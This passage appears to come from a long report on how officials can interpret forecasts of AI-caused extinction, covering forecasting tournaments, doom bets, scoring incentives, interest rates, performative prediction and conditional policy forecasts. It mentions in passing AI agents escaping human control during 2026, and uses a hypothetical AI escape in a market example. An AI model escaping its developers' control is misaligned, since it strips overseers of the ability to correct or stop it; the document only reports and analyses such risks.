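Intelligent people with time, money and opposing views failed to persuade each other, and later scoring found no link between accuracy on the tournament's early questions and worry about extinction. An official therefore has no good way to tell which of them is right, which is a strong argument against announcing either 3% or 0.38% as the risk. She could also conclude that nobody knows and that she should ignore the figures.

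It is a much weaker argument for acting as if the risk were zero, which neither group believed. Despite their different probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 study also thought their own low figures were alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance both "easily cross the threshold of being ‘too damn high’". (People who volunteer for such studies may take small risks unusually seriously.)

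On the other reading, the spread shows how wrong any one group could be. An official who thought the sceptics and the concerned group equally likely to be right would average 0.12% and 20% and get about 10%. To get below 1%, she would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics were right. That much confidence in either group seems hard to justify, because their records on AI don't settle which is right.

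Alexander shows how a private person might respond. Before the tournament he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median. He found many of the sceptics' arguments poor, but thought it would be hypocritical to ignore so many skilled people when he wanted others to listen to experts. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and joked that experts supported keeping one's estimate, because the participants had refused to change theirs.

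Giving weight to high estimates is the better policy when precautions are cheap and easy to reverse, because an official loses little if the sceptics are right. It is harder to defend for a severe restriction, because the 10% figure rests almost entirely on one group. The organisers chose that group's members because they were worried, and deliberately made the two groups the same size. If they had instead invited 11 people who were certain of catastrophe, the same method would have produced about 50%. An official who plans to average forecasts should therefore decide whose to count, and how much, before she sees the numbers.

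## What forecasters are rewarded for

An official deciding whose forecasts to use should also know what the forecasters gain by making them. Prediction markets usually reward accuracy. If a share pays $1 when a candidate wins an election, a trader who thinks the candidate has a 30% chance will buy it below 30 cents and sell it above that price, which pushes the price towards 30 cents.

### Shares nobody can cash

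If a share pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2030, nobody would be left to collect the dollar. Even a trader who puts the risk at 20% has no reason to pay anything for it, unless she hopes to resell it at a higher price. A share that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every future where its owner can spend the money. It should therefore cost a little under $1, and the discount mostly reflects how long its owner has to wait.

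Markets on smaller events have a milder version of the problem. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* argues that they may underestimate the chance of events that tend to accompany extinction. If there were a 20% chance that an AI system escapes its developer's control next year, and half of such escapes would kill everyone before the market paid out, traders would survive in 90% of possible futures. An escape would have happened in only a ninth of those, so a "yes" share paying $1 would be worth about 11 cents to them, even though the chance of an escape is 20%.

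Points on a forecasting platform have the same flaw. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a discussion of Metaculus forecasts, quotes a half-joking comment that the best strategy on the extinction question is to give the lowest probability the site allows. If a forecaster believes the risk is *p*, answers *q*, and expects a score only if humanity survives, her expected logarithmic score is

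(1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)

If humanity survives, a forecaster's score is highest when she reports *q* = 0, whatever she believes. Compared with reporting zero, an honest answer of 1% lowers her score by 0.01 points and an honest 10% lowers it by 0.105, so the most worried forecasters have the most to gain from understating the risk.

Metaculus points give people who answer jzima's question on extinction by 2100 almost no incentive to lie, but also almost no incentive to think hard. One commenter estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist when the question closes in 2100, a 1% chance that a user will be alive, and a 15% chance that the user will care about the points, which multiply to about 1 in 11,000. A question that closes in 2030 is more open to abuse, because the forecaster will probably still want the points.

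### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson proposed trading something that stays valuable until just before a disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, published on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked with years of supplies and always occupied by forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. People would buy tickets for the amateurs' places, and some tickets would be valid only if a particular event had just happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations.

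Hanson would also sell tickets to an ordinary resort on the same condition. The price of a resort ticket would rise with the chance of a diplomatic break. The price of a refuge ticket would rise with that chance and with the chance of a disaster afterward that people in the refuge could survive. Comparing the two prices would give some idea of how dangerous traders thought the break would be.

One reader objected that in a real crisis those in power would confiscate the tickets. A more basic difficulty for AI is that, while a refuge might protect people from an engineered pandemic, few buyers would expect a mine to protect them from a hostile superintelligence, so the tickets would be cheapest for the disasters that most worry people like Hubinger. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* accepts that refuge tickets might partly solve the payout problem, but considers it a bigger problem that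 people are so irrational about such risks and that markets can do so little to correct them.

### Paying the pessimist first

A simpler fix is for the sceptic to pay at the start. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has ended only if no biological humans are alive on the Earth's surface.

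Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if he thinks the risk is above 50%. But most people would rather have money now than in 13 years. If he discounts future money at a real rate of *r* a year, he breaks even when the risk is

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

| Yearly discount rate | Risk at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

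The same bet could thus come from someone who thinks doom is more likely than not or from someone who is short of cash. Caplan recognized this. He would double his money in 13 years, a real return of about 5.5% a year, and he described the bet as mainly one that real interest rates would stay below that level. His own view of the risk hardly matters either, because if the world ends, the money would be worthless to him even if he had kept it.

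A pessimist who can get a bank loan below 5.5% should prefer the loan, however sure she is of doom, because she would also have to repay the bank only if the world survives. Critics made this point about a much larger bet in 2024, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. A sceptic paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. In return, Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027, which is a real interest rate of about 21% a year.

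Colbourn thought he had a roughly even chance of never having to repay. Banks had turned him down because he had no steady income, but he could already borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. He worried, however, that the rate would rise and that he might lose his collateral. He said that his major motivation was "signalling", or backing his view with money, and he offered to bet up to $250,000. The high price he accepted is good evidence that he was sincere, but only a rough guide to his probability.

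The sceptic had to consider that Colbourn might not repay him. He compared the bet with shares earning 5% a year and calculated that the bet was better if he could expect at least 60% of the repayment. Part of the 21% therefore compensates him for the risk of default. Colbourn tried to find a way to guarantee payment, but was told that a contract secured on his house probably couldn't be enforced. He could have left the money with a third party, but then he would have had to set aside €20,000 to get €10,000 for his cause, and one critic pointed out that he could do better by donating.

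Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that only one more person had taken up his terms, for $250 against $500. He also says he has never met an AI doomer who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks anyone who took the view seriously would. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. But someone who gives it 10% thinks there is a 90% chance she will have to repay her debts, so we can't tell from her ordinary savings whether she believes her forecast.

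### Predicting the other forecasters

Another solution is to score forecasters without using the outcome. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Organisers divide people with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person more the closer their prediction is to the other group's median forecast.

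*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might produce honest work. In its example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

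The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about things like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy and a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, while the third group's prizes were drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate. Their median scores were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the third group's average, which a few very bad forecasts had pulled down. The third group's median was only 0.34 better than that average. When the researchers scored people's whole range of forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

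So people work about as hard to match a good panel as to match reality. But the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within the month, so participants could expect the panel to be close to the truth. Forecasts of human extinction are never scored against the outcome, so each group only has to match the other.

The second test looks more like a policy question. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how 13 possible policies would change that number. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of their rankings fit later research, such as the low one they gave a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But they rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several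 later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

The death forecasts show that teams can agree and still be wrong. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but about 379,000 people died in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters had read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so two separate teams could easily make the same mistake. When the organisers asked afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, typically by about 15%.

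Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares both about the truth and about the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average of her own belief and what she expects others to say. In their model, this does no harm because she expects everyone else's information to point, on average, where hers does. Forecasters of AI catastrophe know that others disagree with them. If a forecaster believes 10%, expects the other group to say 1%, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth, she should answer

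0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Since the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions and published the medians, anyone in a similar tournament can start from those figures and adjust them slightly. This would be easier than analyzing the risks of AI and would probably earn more. Estimates could then converge over the years even if no one learned anything. The 2022 tournament gives this prediction about incentives little support, because the final medians of experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight, but its participants had no earlier medians to copy.

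Secret information is also a problem. Karger and colleagues reply that if each person on a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. That argument applies to a fact in an untranslated article, but not to what an employee knows about an AI model her company hasn't released.

### What interest rates might show

Bond traders have much more money at stake than forecasters on a panel. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect either very fast growth or extinction. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly

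impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × yearly growth

where *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. If *γ* is 1, growth of 30% instead of 2% would add 28 percentage points to the rate.

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin gave the 30-year real interest rate as 2.75%, which was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal range. He concluded that markets were not confidently expecting a transformation soon.

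The theory is much less informative about the probabilities that forecasters dispute. If every saver believed in a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and no risk afterwards, the 30-year rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. A 2% chance would add 0.07 points. Halperin says long-term rates have risen by about three points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy, so nobody could detect changes this small. An official also could not tell from a large rise in rates whether savers expected utopia or extinction.

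Another objection is that the best-informed investors can't easily move interest rates. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* describes an asset that pays $100 one day after AI transforms the world. Its final owner would be dead, or so rich that the money hardly mattered, so nobody should buy it earlier except in the hope of reselling it to someone more foolish. An investor who foresees the transformation can spend more of her own money, but even a billionaire's spending is tiny compared with global assets of around $500 trillion. Moving rates would require tens of millions of ordinary savers to change their behaviour, so rates reflect the views of the upper middle class more than those of experts. One commenter replied that investors who expect powerful AI soon bet on it by buying shares in AI companies, which would keep their value in many futures. But these investors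 are betting on AI's success, and share prices are a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

Economists disagree about whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Decker (2025) suggests in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that if AI creates much better things to buy, people may save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

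The evidence so far fits those doubts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell most around releases that were followed by Metaculus forecasters predicting an earlier arrival of general AI. On the simple theory, an average release would have reduced investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world of unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to make investors think both outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save a lot, but say their data can't show which is right. Bond markets seem to react to AI, but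 an official can't turn that reaction into a probability of catastrophe.

### Whether the logarithmic score inflates estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring pushes forecasts up. They argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally choose the higher end, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a mistaken forecast of zero.

That isn't what the score rewards. Take a forecaster who is 90% sure that the risk of some AI disaster is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 20%. Her mean estimate is

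0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

The table shows the score she can expect from three answers. In both columns, closer to zero is better.

| Answer | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (her median) | −0.145 | 0.0209 |
| 2.09% (her mean) | −0.102 | 0.0205 |
| 20% (the top of her range) | −0.252 | 0.0525 |

The mean scores best of the three under both rules, and the top of her range scores worst. This holds for any proper scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards the mean, but object that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call someone's true belief. Here the mean is 21 times the median, so readers who see "2%" may not realise that she thinks the risk is probably much lower.

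But for a decision about whether to guard against the disaster, 2.09% is the right figure. Most of the danger comes from the one-in-ten chance that the risk is much higher than the median, and an official who used the median would ignore that chance. If the disaster would cost 1,000 units and preparations that cost 10 would halve the risk, the preparations would save 10.45 units on average. Using the median, the official would estimate a saving of only 0.5 and wrongly reject them.

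Forecasters who followed their incentives would give too low a probability for extinction itself. Someone who has learned from years of ordinary questions never to go near zero might keep doing so out of habit, but the score would no longer reward it.

### Motives outside the score

Most people who publish a p(doom) don't expect anyone to score it, so motives other than a good score may matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several influences that would push estimates up: people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, people worried about existential risk may be drawn to forecasting, and a high p(doom) seems to have become a way for people in the AI safety community to show commitment to the cause.

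The evidence that worry about extinction draws people into forecasting is mixed. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had ties to the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI was already common. But far fewer of the superforecasters had such ties, and they put the risk of extinction from AI much lower than the AI experts did. If worry does draw people in, it had little visible effect on the superforecasters, though volunteers on Metaculus may be different.

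Selection doesn't show that anyone is wrong, either. Someone who studies the arguments, concludes that AI is dangerous and then takes a job in safety research holds the belief for the same reasons as before. But an official would be mistaken to treat a room full of such people as a representative sample of everyone who has studied the question. Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to work at the companies that build it, or resign as Coxon did, leaving less worried colleagues behind. A survey that asked people for their estimates before they chose a career, and again some years later, could separate the effects of selection from the influence of colleagues.

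Colbourn's bet is a documented case of signalling. He said he made it to persuade others to take his view seriously, though he could still have believed it. For the community as a whole, Narayanan and Kapoor offer an impression of signalling but no data. People can also interpret the same number differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her p(doom) of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism, which bewildered experts. Sceptics also have reputations to protect. A professional forecaster or bond trader who predicts the end of the world will look foolish if it doesn't happen and get no credit if it does, which is a reason to keep such worries quiet. This motive is as plausible as the others and as hard to measure.

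AI companies could gain from both high and low estimates. Talk of extinction makes a company's technology sound powerful, and might help it win investment or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Assurances of safety help it sell products and avoid restrictions. Anthropic's public statements could reflect both motives, since Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going really badly while the company rates the risk from its present models as low. But its staff may simply expect future models to be far more dangerous than today's. A commercial motive could explain almost anything a company says, so pointing to one doesn't show which statements are false.

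Statements that hurt the speaker deserve somewhat more weight. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence reflects badly on his employer, and Coxon gave up his job, so it is less likely that either was just promoting the company. Both could still have been honest but badly mistaken about the risk. An official could learn more by comparing what companies tell investors with what they tell regulators, or by asking company employees for anonymous estimates.

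## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may still change the risk by publishing her estimate, because governments and companies can act on it. Her estimate may also already account for precautions she expects them to take, so an official who cites it as a reason to skip those precautions would be mistaken. Even if the estimate is accurate, the official can't learn from it how a particular policy would change the risk.

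### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody worries about it, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to remove one point of risk:

true risk = 20% − published forecast

| Published forecast | True risk | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
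| 5% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.04 |

Only a forecast of 10% is accurate once people have responded to it. A forecast of 20% does the most good and gets the best score, but it turns out to be false because people believed it. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. Here she can, so she would score better by publishing 20% even though she knows it to be wrong.

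Doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of machine-learning predictions that affect their own outcomes, uses this example. But a forecaster who exaggerates for the public good relies on people's trust. Suppose officials normally respond to her forecasts by removing one percentage point of risk for each point she forecasts. If they find out that she exaggerates and start halving her figures, a forecast of 20% will remove only 10 points of risk.

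Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. A company that hears dangerous AI is inevitable may decide to build it before its rivals do. Suppose the risk is 5% plus half the published forecast. Again, 10% is the only accurate forecast, but now a forecast of zero does the most good, since it leaves a risk of only 5%. An official who knows that a forecast of 10% is accurate therefore can't tell whether a higher forecast would have made the world safer or more dangerous.

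Some forecasters openly want both accuracy and influence. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that they aim to predict accurately in *AI 2027*, and that they also hope to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. They wrote one ending in which the race to build AI continues and another in which it slows down. If the scenario leads readers to change what happens, it will look less accurate.

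### What the mathematics proves

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public prediction can make it false. According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954 by proving that a correct public prediction exists even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon proved the same for elections.

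Their proofs rely on a fixed-point theorem. A graph can show the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. If people's reactions change continuously with the forecast, as the proofs assume, the curve has no jumps and must meet the diagonal line, where the forecast equals the risk. The proofs don't provide a practical way to find that forecast.

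Real governments often react in jumps. Suppose that officials take precautions only if the forecast is at least 5%, and that the risk is 10% without precautions and 2% with them. Any forecast below 5% is then too low, and any forecast of 5% or more is too high. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get round this by choosing at random between two numbers. If she publishes a figure just below 5% three times in eight and 5% the rest of the time, the average risk is

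3/8 × 10% + 5/8 × 2% = 5%

which matches her average forecast. This might be good enough for someone who makes thousands of predictions about loans or exam results. It is little help with a single forecast of extinction, since anyone who hears "5%" and knows how the government behaves can work out that the risk is really 2%.

Perdomo also shows that a forecast can match the outcomes on average and still score worse than any other. In his example, people react to the forecast in a way that makes the event's probability close to the forecast, but slightly nearer 50%. Forecasts of about 50% are right on average but give no indication of whether the event will happen. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both score far better, because each makes the outcome nearly certain. Someone who saw only a good score could not tell whether the forecaster had helped to prevent the event or to cause it.

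In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when someone keeps correcting a model in response to the outcomes it influences. For example, a bank might charge a customer more interest because its model predicts that she will default, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if no other model would be more accurate on the outcomes that occur when the first one is used.

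"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if small changes to the model have sufficiently small effects on the world, and if the penalty for errors is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl). If any of these assumptions fails, the process may never settle. In the example in the table, a forecaster who starts at 5% finds that the risk is 15%, publishes 15%, finds that the risk is now 5%, and alternates between the two forever. If each point of forecast removed only half a point from a starting risk of 15%, her forecasts would go from 5% to 12.5%, 8.75% and 10.6%, and soon settle at 10%.

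AIRO's models can't correct their weekly forecasts in this way, because nobody observes how many AI catastrophes follow each forecast. The theory shows that a public forecast of AI catastrophe could be right, but it gives an official no reason to think forecasters have found the right one.

### Judging a warning afterwards

In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that Covid would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow it. The British government announced a lockdown a week later. Both countries' death tolls that year were far below these estimates. Critics said that the epidemiologists had exaggerated, and defenders replied that the estimates assumed no precautions. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes the general point that a disease forecast can look wrong in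 hindsight largely because people acted on it.

Counting deaths can't settle the argument, because nobody saw how the epidemic would have gone without precautions. Even without orders, people would have avoided each other to some extent. The defenders' reply was reasonable because the epidemiologists had stated their assumption in advance. A forecaster who states no such condition, and says after a decade without a catastrophe that her warning must have worked, deserves much less credit.

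The same argument may soon arise about AI. Within days of the extinction warnings of September 2026, Amodei called for companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, called this a "nonrational decision" and took the sudden agreement around it as a bad sign. The timing doesn't prove that the warnings caused Amodei's appeal, since AI agents had also escaped human control several times that year. If companies slow down and humanity survives to 2036, some people will say that Hubinger was wrong and others that his warning worked. Both could be mistaken, because even by his estimate, survival may have been up to 90% likely.

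### Which precautions the number already includes

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at about 10%. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) notes that this estimate already accounts for the serious effort Ord expected people to make to reduce the risk. McAleese thinks the risk would probably be far higher without that effort. He guesses 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022, after only a little alignment research, and perhaps 90% or more if nobody had done any.

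A low estimate is a poor argument against precautions if the forecaster assumed that they would be taken. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the risk is 40% without precautions, expects the world to take precautions that remove three quarters of it, and publishes 10%. An official who decides that 10% is tolerable and cancels the precautions will face a risk of 40%. Supporters of a programme who promise that it would halve the 10% may also be mistaken. They may be counting its benefit twice, because the forecaster may have assumed that it would go ahead.

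Asteroid forecasts don't have this problem because they can leave out human action. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about 1 in a million per century, so a system that deflected half of the dangerous ones would reduce it to about 1 in 2 million. For AI, "no intervention" could mean no new laws, no safety research by companies, or no effort to make AI do what its users want, and the risk would be very different in each case.

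LEAP's experts also seem to have allowed for a good deal of government action in their estimates. Some forecasters expected protective laws after smaller disasters, and the experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system, rising to 75% by 2034. An official therefore can't fairly cite LEAP's low estimates as a reason not to make such rules.

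*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasters access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if each lab continued its current and planned research. A regulator could use these estimates to decide when to step in.

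This would give the regulator a clear baseline, but it would also make high forecasts hard to test. If the regulator stopped every project with a forecast above 5%, the condition that research continues would fail for those projects, and nobody would learn whether their forecasts were right. Only the low forecasts could be properly tested, so the regulator could discover that the forecasters had underestimated the risk but not that they had overestimated it.

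### Why a conditional forecast doesn't give a policy's effect

Since LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, it is tempting to conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold. But the experts were comparing possible futures that may differ in many ways besides the speed of AI. In the following invented example, speed has no effect on the risk at all:

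| | Companies and countries race | They cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible futures | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe, whatever the speed | 11% | 1% |

Nine tenths of the futures with rapid progress involve a race, compared with only a tenth of those with slow progress. The conditional forecasts are therefore

Rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

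Slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These match LEAP's figures exactly, although a government that slowed AI down without ending the race would achieve nothing.

Optimists and pessimists among LEAP's forecasters agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. So some of the gap between 2% and 10% probably reflects the effect of speed, but the figures don't show how much. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

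The effect of a slowdown would also depend on its cause. A technical obstacle would hold up every company. If one country imposes a pause, others may carry on, and chips will keep improving, so companies could advance very quickly once the pause ends. But a pause might do more good than a technical obstacle if researchers used the time to work on safety.

A delay could affect other dangers too. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point, because alignment researchers would have longer to work. Natural disasters would add only about 0.0001 percentage points to the total risk in that year. But people would face dangers such as engineered pandemics for longer without help from a well-aligned superintelligence.

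LEAP's experts don't seem to expect a large effect of this kind. If progress is rapid, their median for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, of which AI accounts for about 10 points. If progress is slow, they attribute roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. With AI at 2%, that makes the total about 7%, so the other dangers come to about 5 points in both cases. (This is rough, because medians of different answers need not fit together.)

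AIRO's conditional forecasts have the same limitation. The models' estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 given faster progress, but faster progress might be dangerous in itself or might be a sign of heavier investment and looser rules. The factor is much smaller than LEAP's, partly because AIRO compares a fairly fast six months with the models' ordinary forecast, while LEAP compares two very different worlds in 2030.

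Before using AIRO's preliminary forecasts for different policies, an official should check how the Forecasting Research Institute worded the questions, because such forecasts can be misleading. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes an employee asking Claude Opus 5, one of AIRO's original models, about a pause on training the most advanced AI. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event doing over $1 billion in damage if Congress passed a pause by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

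Opus 5's forecast gave Congress only a 1.5% chance of passing a pause. According to its explanation, such a sudden change would almost certainly follow some great shock, and that shock, not the pause, might cause a disaster. This was a sensible answer to the question, but an official who read only the two probabilities of disaster would conclude that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

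### Trying to forecast what a policy would do

One remedy is to add more conditions. In the example of racing and cooperation, an official could ask for separate forecasts for futures with and without a race. She would get 11% with a race and 1% without one, whether progress was rapid or slow, and would see that speed made no difference. Ten yes-or-no conditions, though, produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Alexander points out that asking people for that many forecasts would be crazy, but that AI models could produce them at a modest cost.

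McCaslin and colleagues had experts build a much smaller version by hand, as simplified networks of linked questions. FutureSearch thinks AI agents can now overcome the obstacles to building larger ones. Alexander writes that at least one company already tries to make causal forecasts by combining conditions, but that there are no studies of how well this works.

The official would also have to choose the right conditions. If she doesn't ask about the race, the answers will still mislead her. But if slowing AI down would itself persuade countries to cooperate, comparing rapid and slow progress separately in futures with and without a race would hide the main benefit of slowing down.

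FutureSearch has tried a simpler method, which it calls a decision forecast. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to predict the outcome of each option, including how other people would react. The company says this works only if one particular person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A foundation considering a grant fits this description well, but Congress doesn't. FutureSearch admits it has not fixed its own example about the pause. It judges the method by reading the AI's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than a test against known effects.

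Random choice would avoid the problem of hidden causes. If a regulator drew lots to decide which AI companies get outside inspectors, the inspected companies would differ from the others only by chance. A forecast conditional on the draw would then be a forecast of the inspectors' effect. FutureSearch lists randomisation among several partial fixes that the blogger Dynomight catalogued in 2022. In AI policy, randomisation would suit small measures such as inspections or grants, though the results would be noisy because there are so few leading companies. No government is likely to decide at random whether to halt AI development, and one that did could observe the outcome of only one of the two choices.

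Researchers can run a simulated world many times. In 2017 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, proposed using computer-played games of *Civilization* to test forecasts of what might have been. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did something similar with AI forecasters. They ran eight games of *Freeciv*, each with five computer-controlled civilisations, paused them at turn 60, and replayed each game 1,000 times from that point to find out how often various events happened.

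Twenty-four AI models read a report on each game and made forecasts. The researchers then revealed one fact about what happened later and asked the same question again. When the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they were poor at judging how far to move them. The typical errors below are the square roots of the average squared errors.

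| Forecast after the fact was known | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 0.119 | 34 percentage points |
| Average from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True original probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the simple average from other games. On average, the models would have done about as well if they had kept their first forecasts after learning the new fact. An official should therefore be wary of the exact size of AIRO's factor of 1.42, even if she trusts its direction. The test may understate what the models can do, though, because Lee and colleagues ran them with as little reasoning as possible. The models also saw only a written summary, while the replays started from the full state of the game.

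These *Freeciv* questions were conditional but not causal, because the researchers revealed facts without changing anything in the game. To test causal forecasts, they simulated an epidemic in four regions of 5,000 people each and asked the models to predict infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the main comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable ones generally did better. But when the researchers asked about the same epidemics without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat textbook equations.

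AI models can predict some of the effects of an intervention when given information about how it works. The epidemic reports described how the disease spread, and the question stated that the vaccine cut the chance of infection by 95% per exposure. Nobody can give a forecaster comparable figures for a pause in AI development.

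## How much the exact number matters to policy and personal decisions

Officials who can't predict a policy's effect can still calculate how large the effect would have to be to justify the cost. American agencies do this for road safety and pollution by putting a price on small risks. If people would pay an average of $1,000 each to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Regulators call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a typical figure.

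About 340 million people live in the United States. A measure that cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore be worth up to

340 million × $10 million × 0.001 = $3.4 trillion

The total risk doesn't appear in this calculation, so cutting it from 10% to 9.9% is worth as much as cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%.

### What a measure has to achieve

Shulman and Thornley estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that AI safety research and governance might cost the United States up to $10 billion over a decade. A wider programme that also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics would cost less than $400 billion. They also mention a much smaller measure, $20 million in research grants from the National Science Foundation. The Stanford economist Charles Jones recommends spending far more, at least 1% of GDP, on reducing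 the risk from AI. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at over $310 billion a year, or about $3.1 trillion over a decade.

The table shows which of these would be worth the money if they cut the risk by 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 percentage points.

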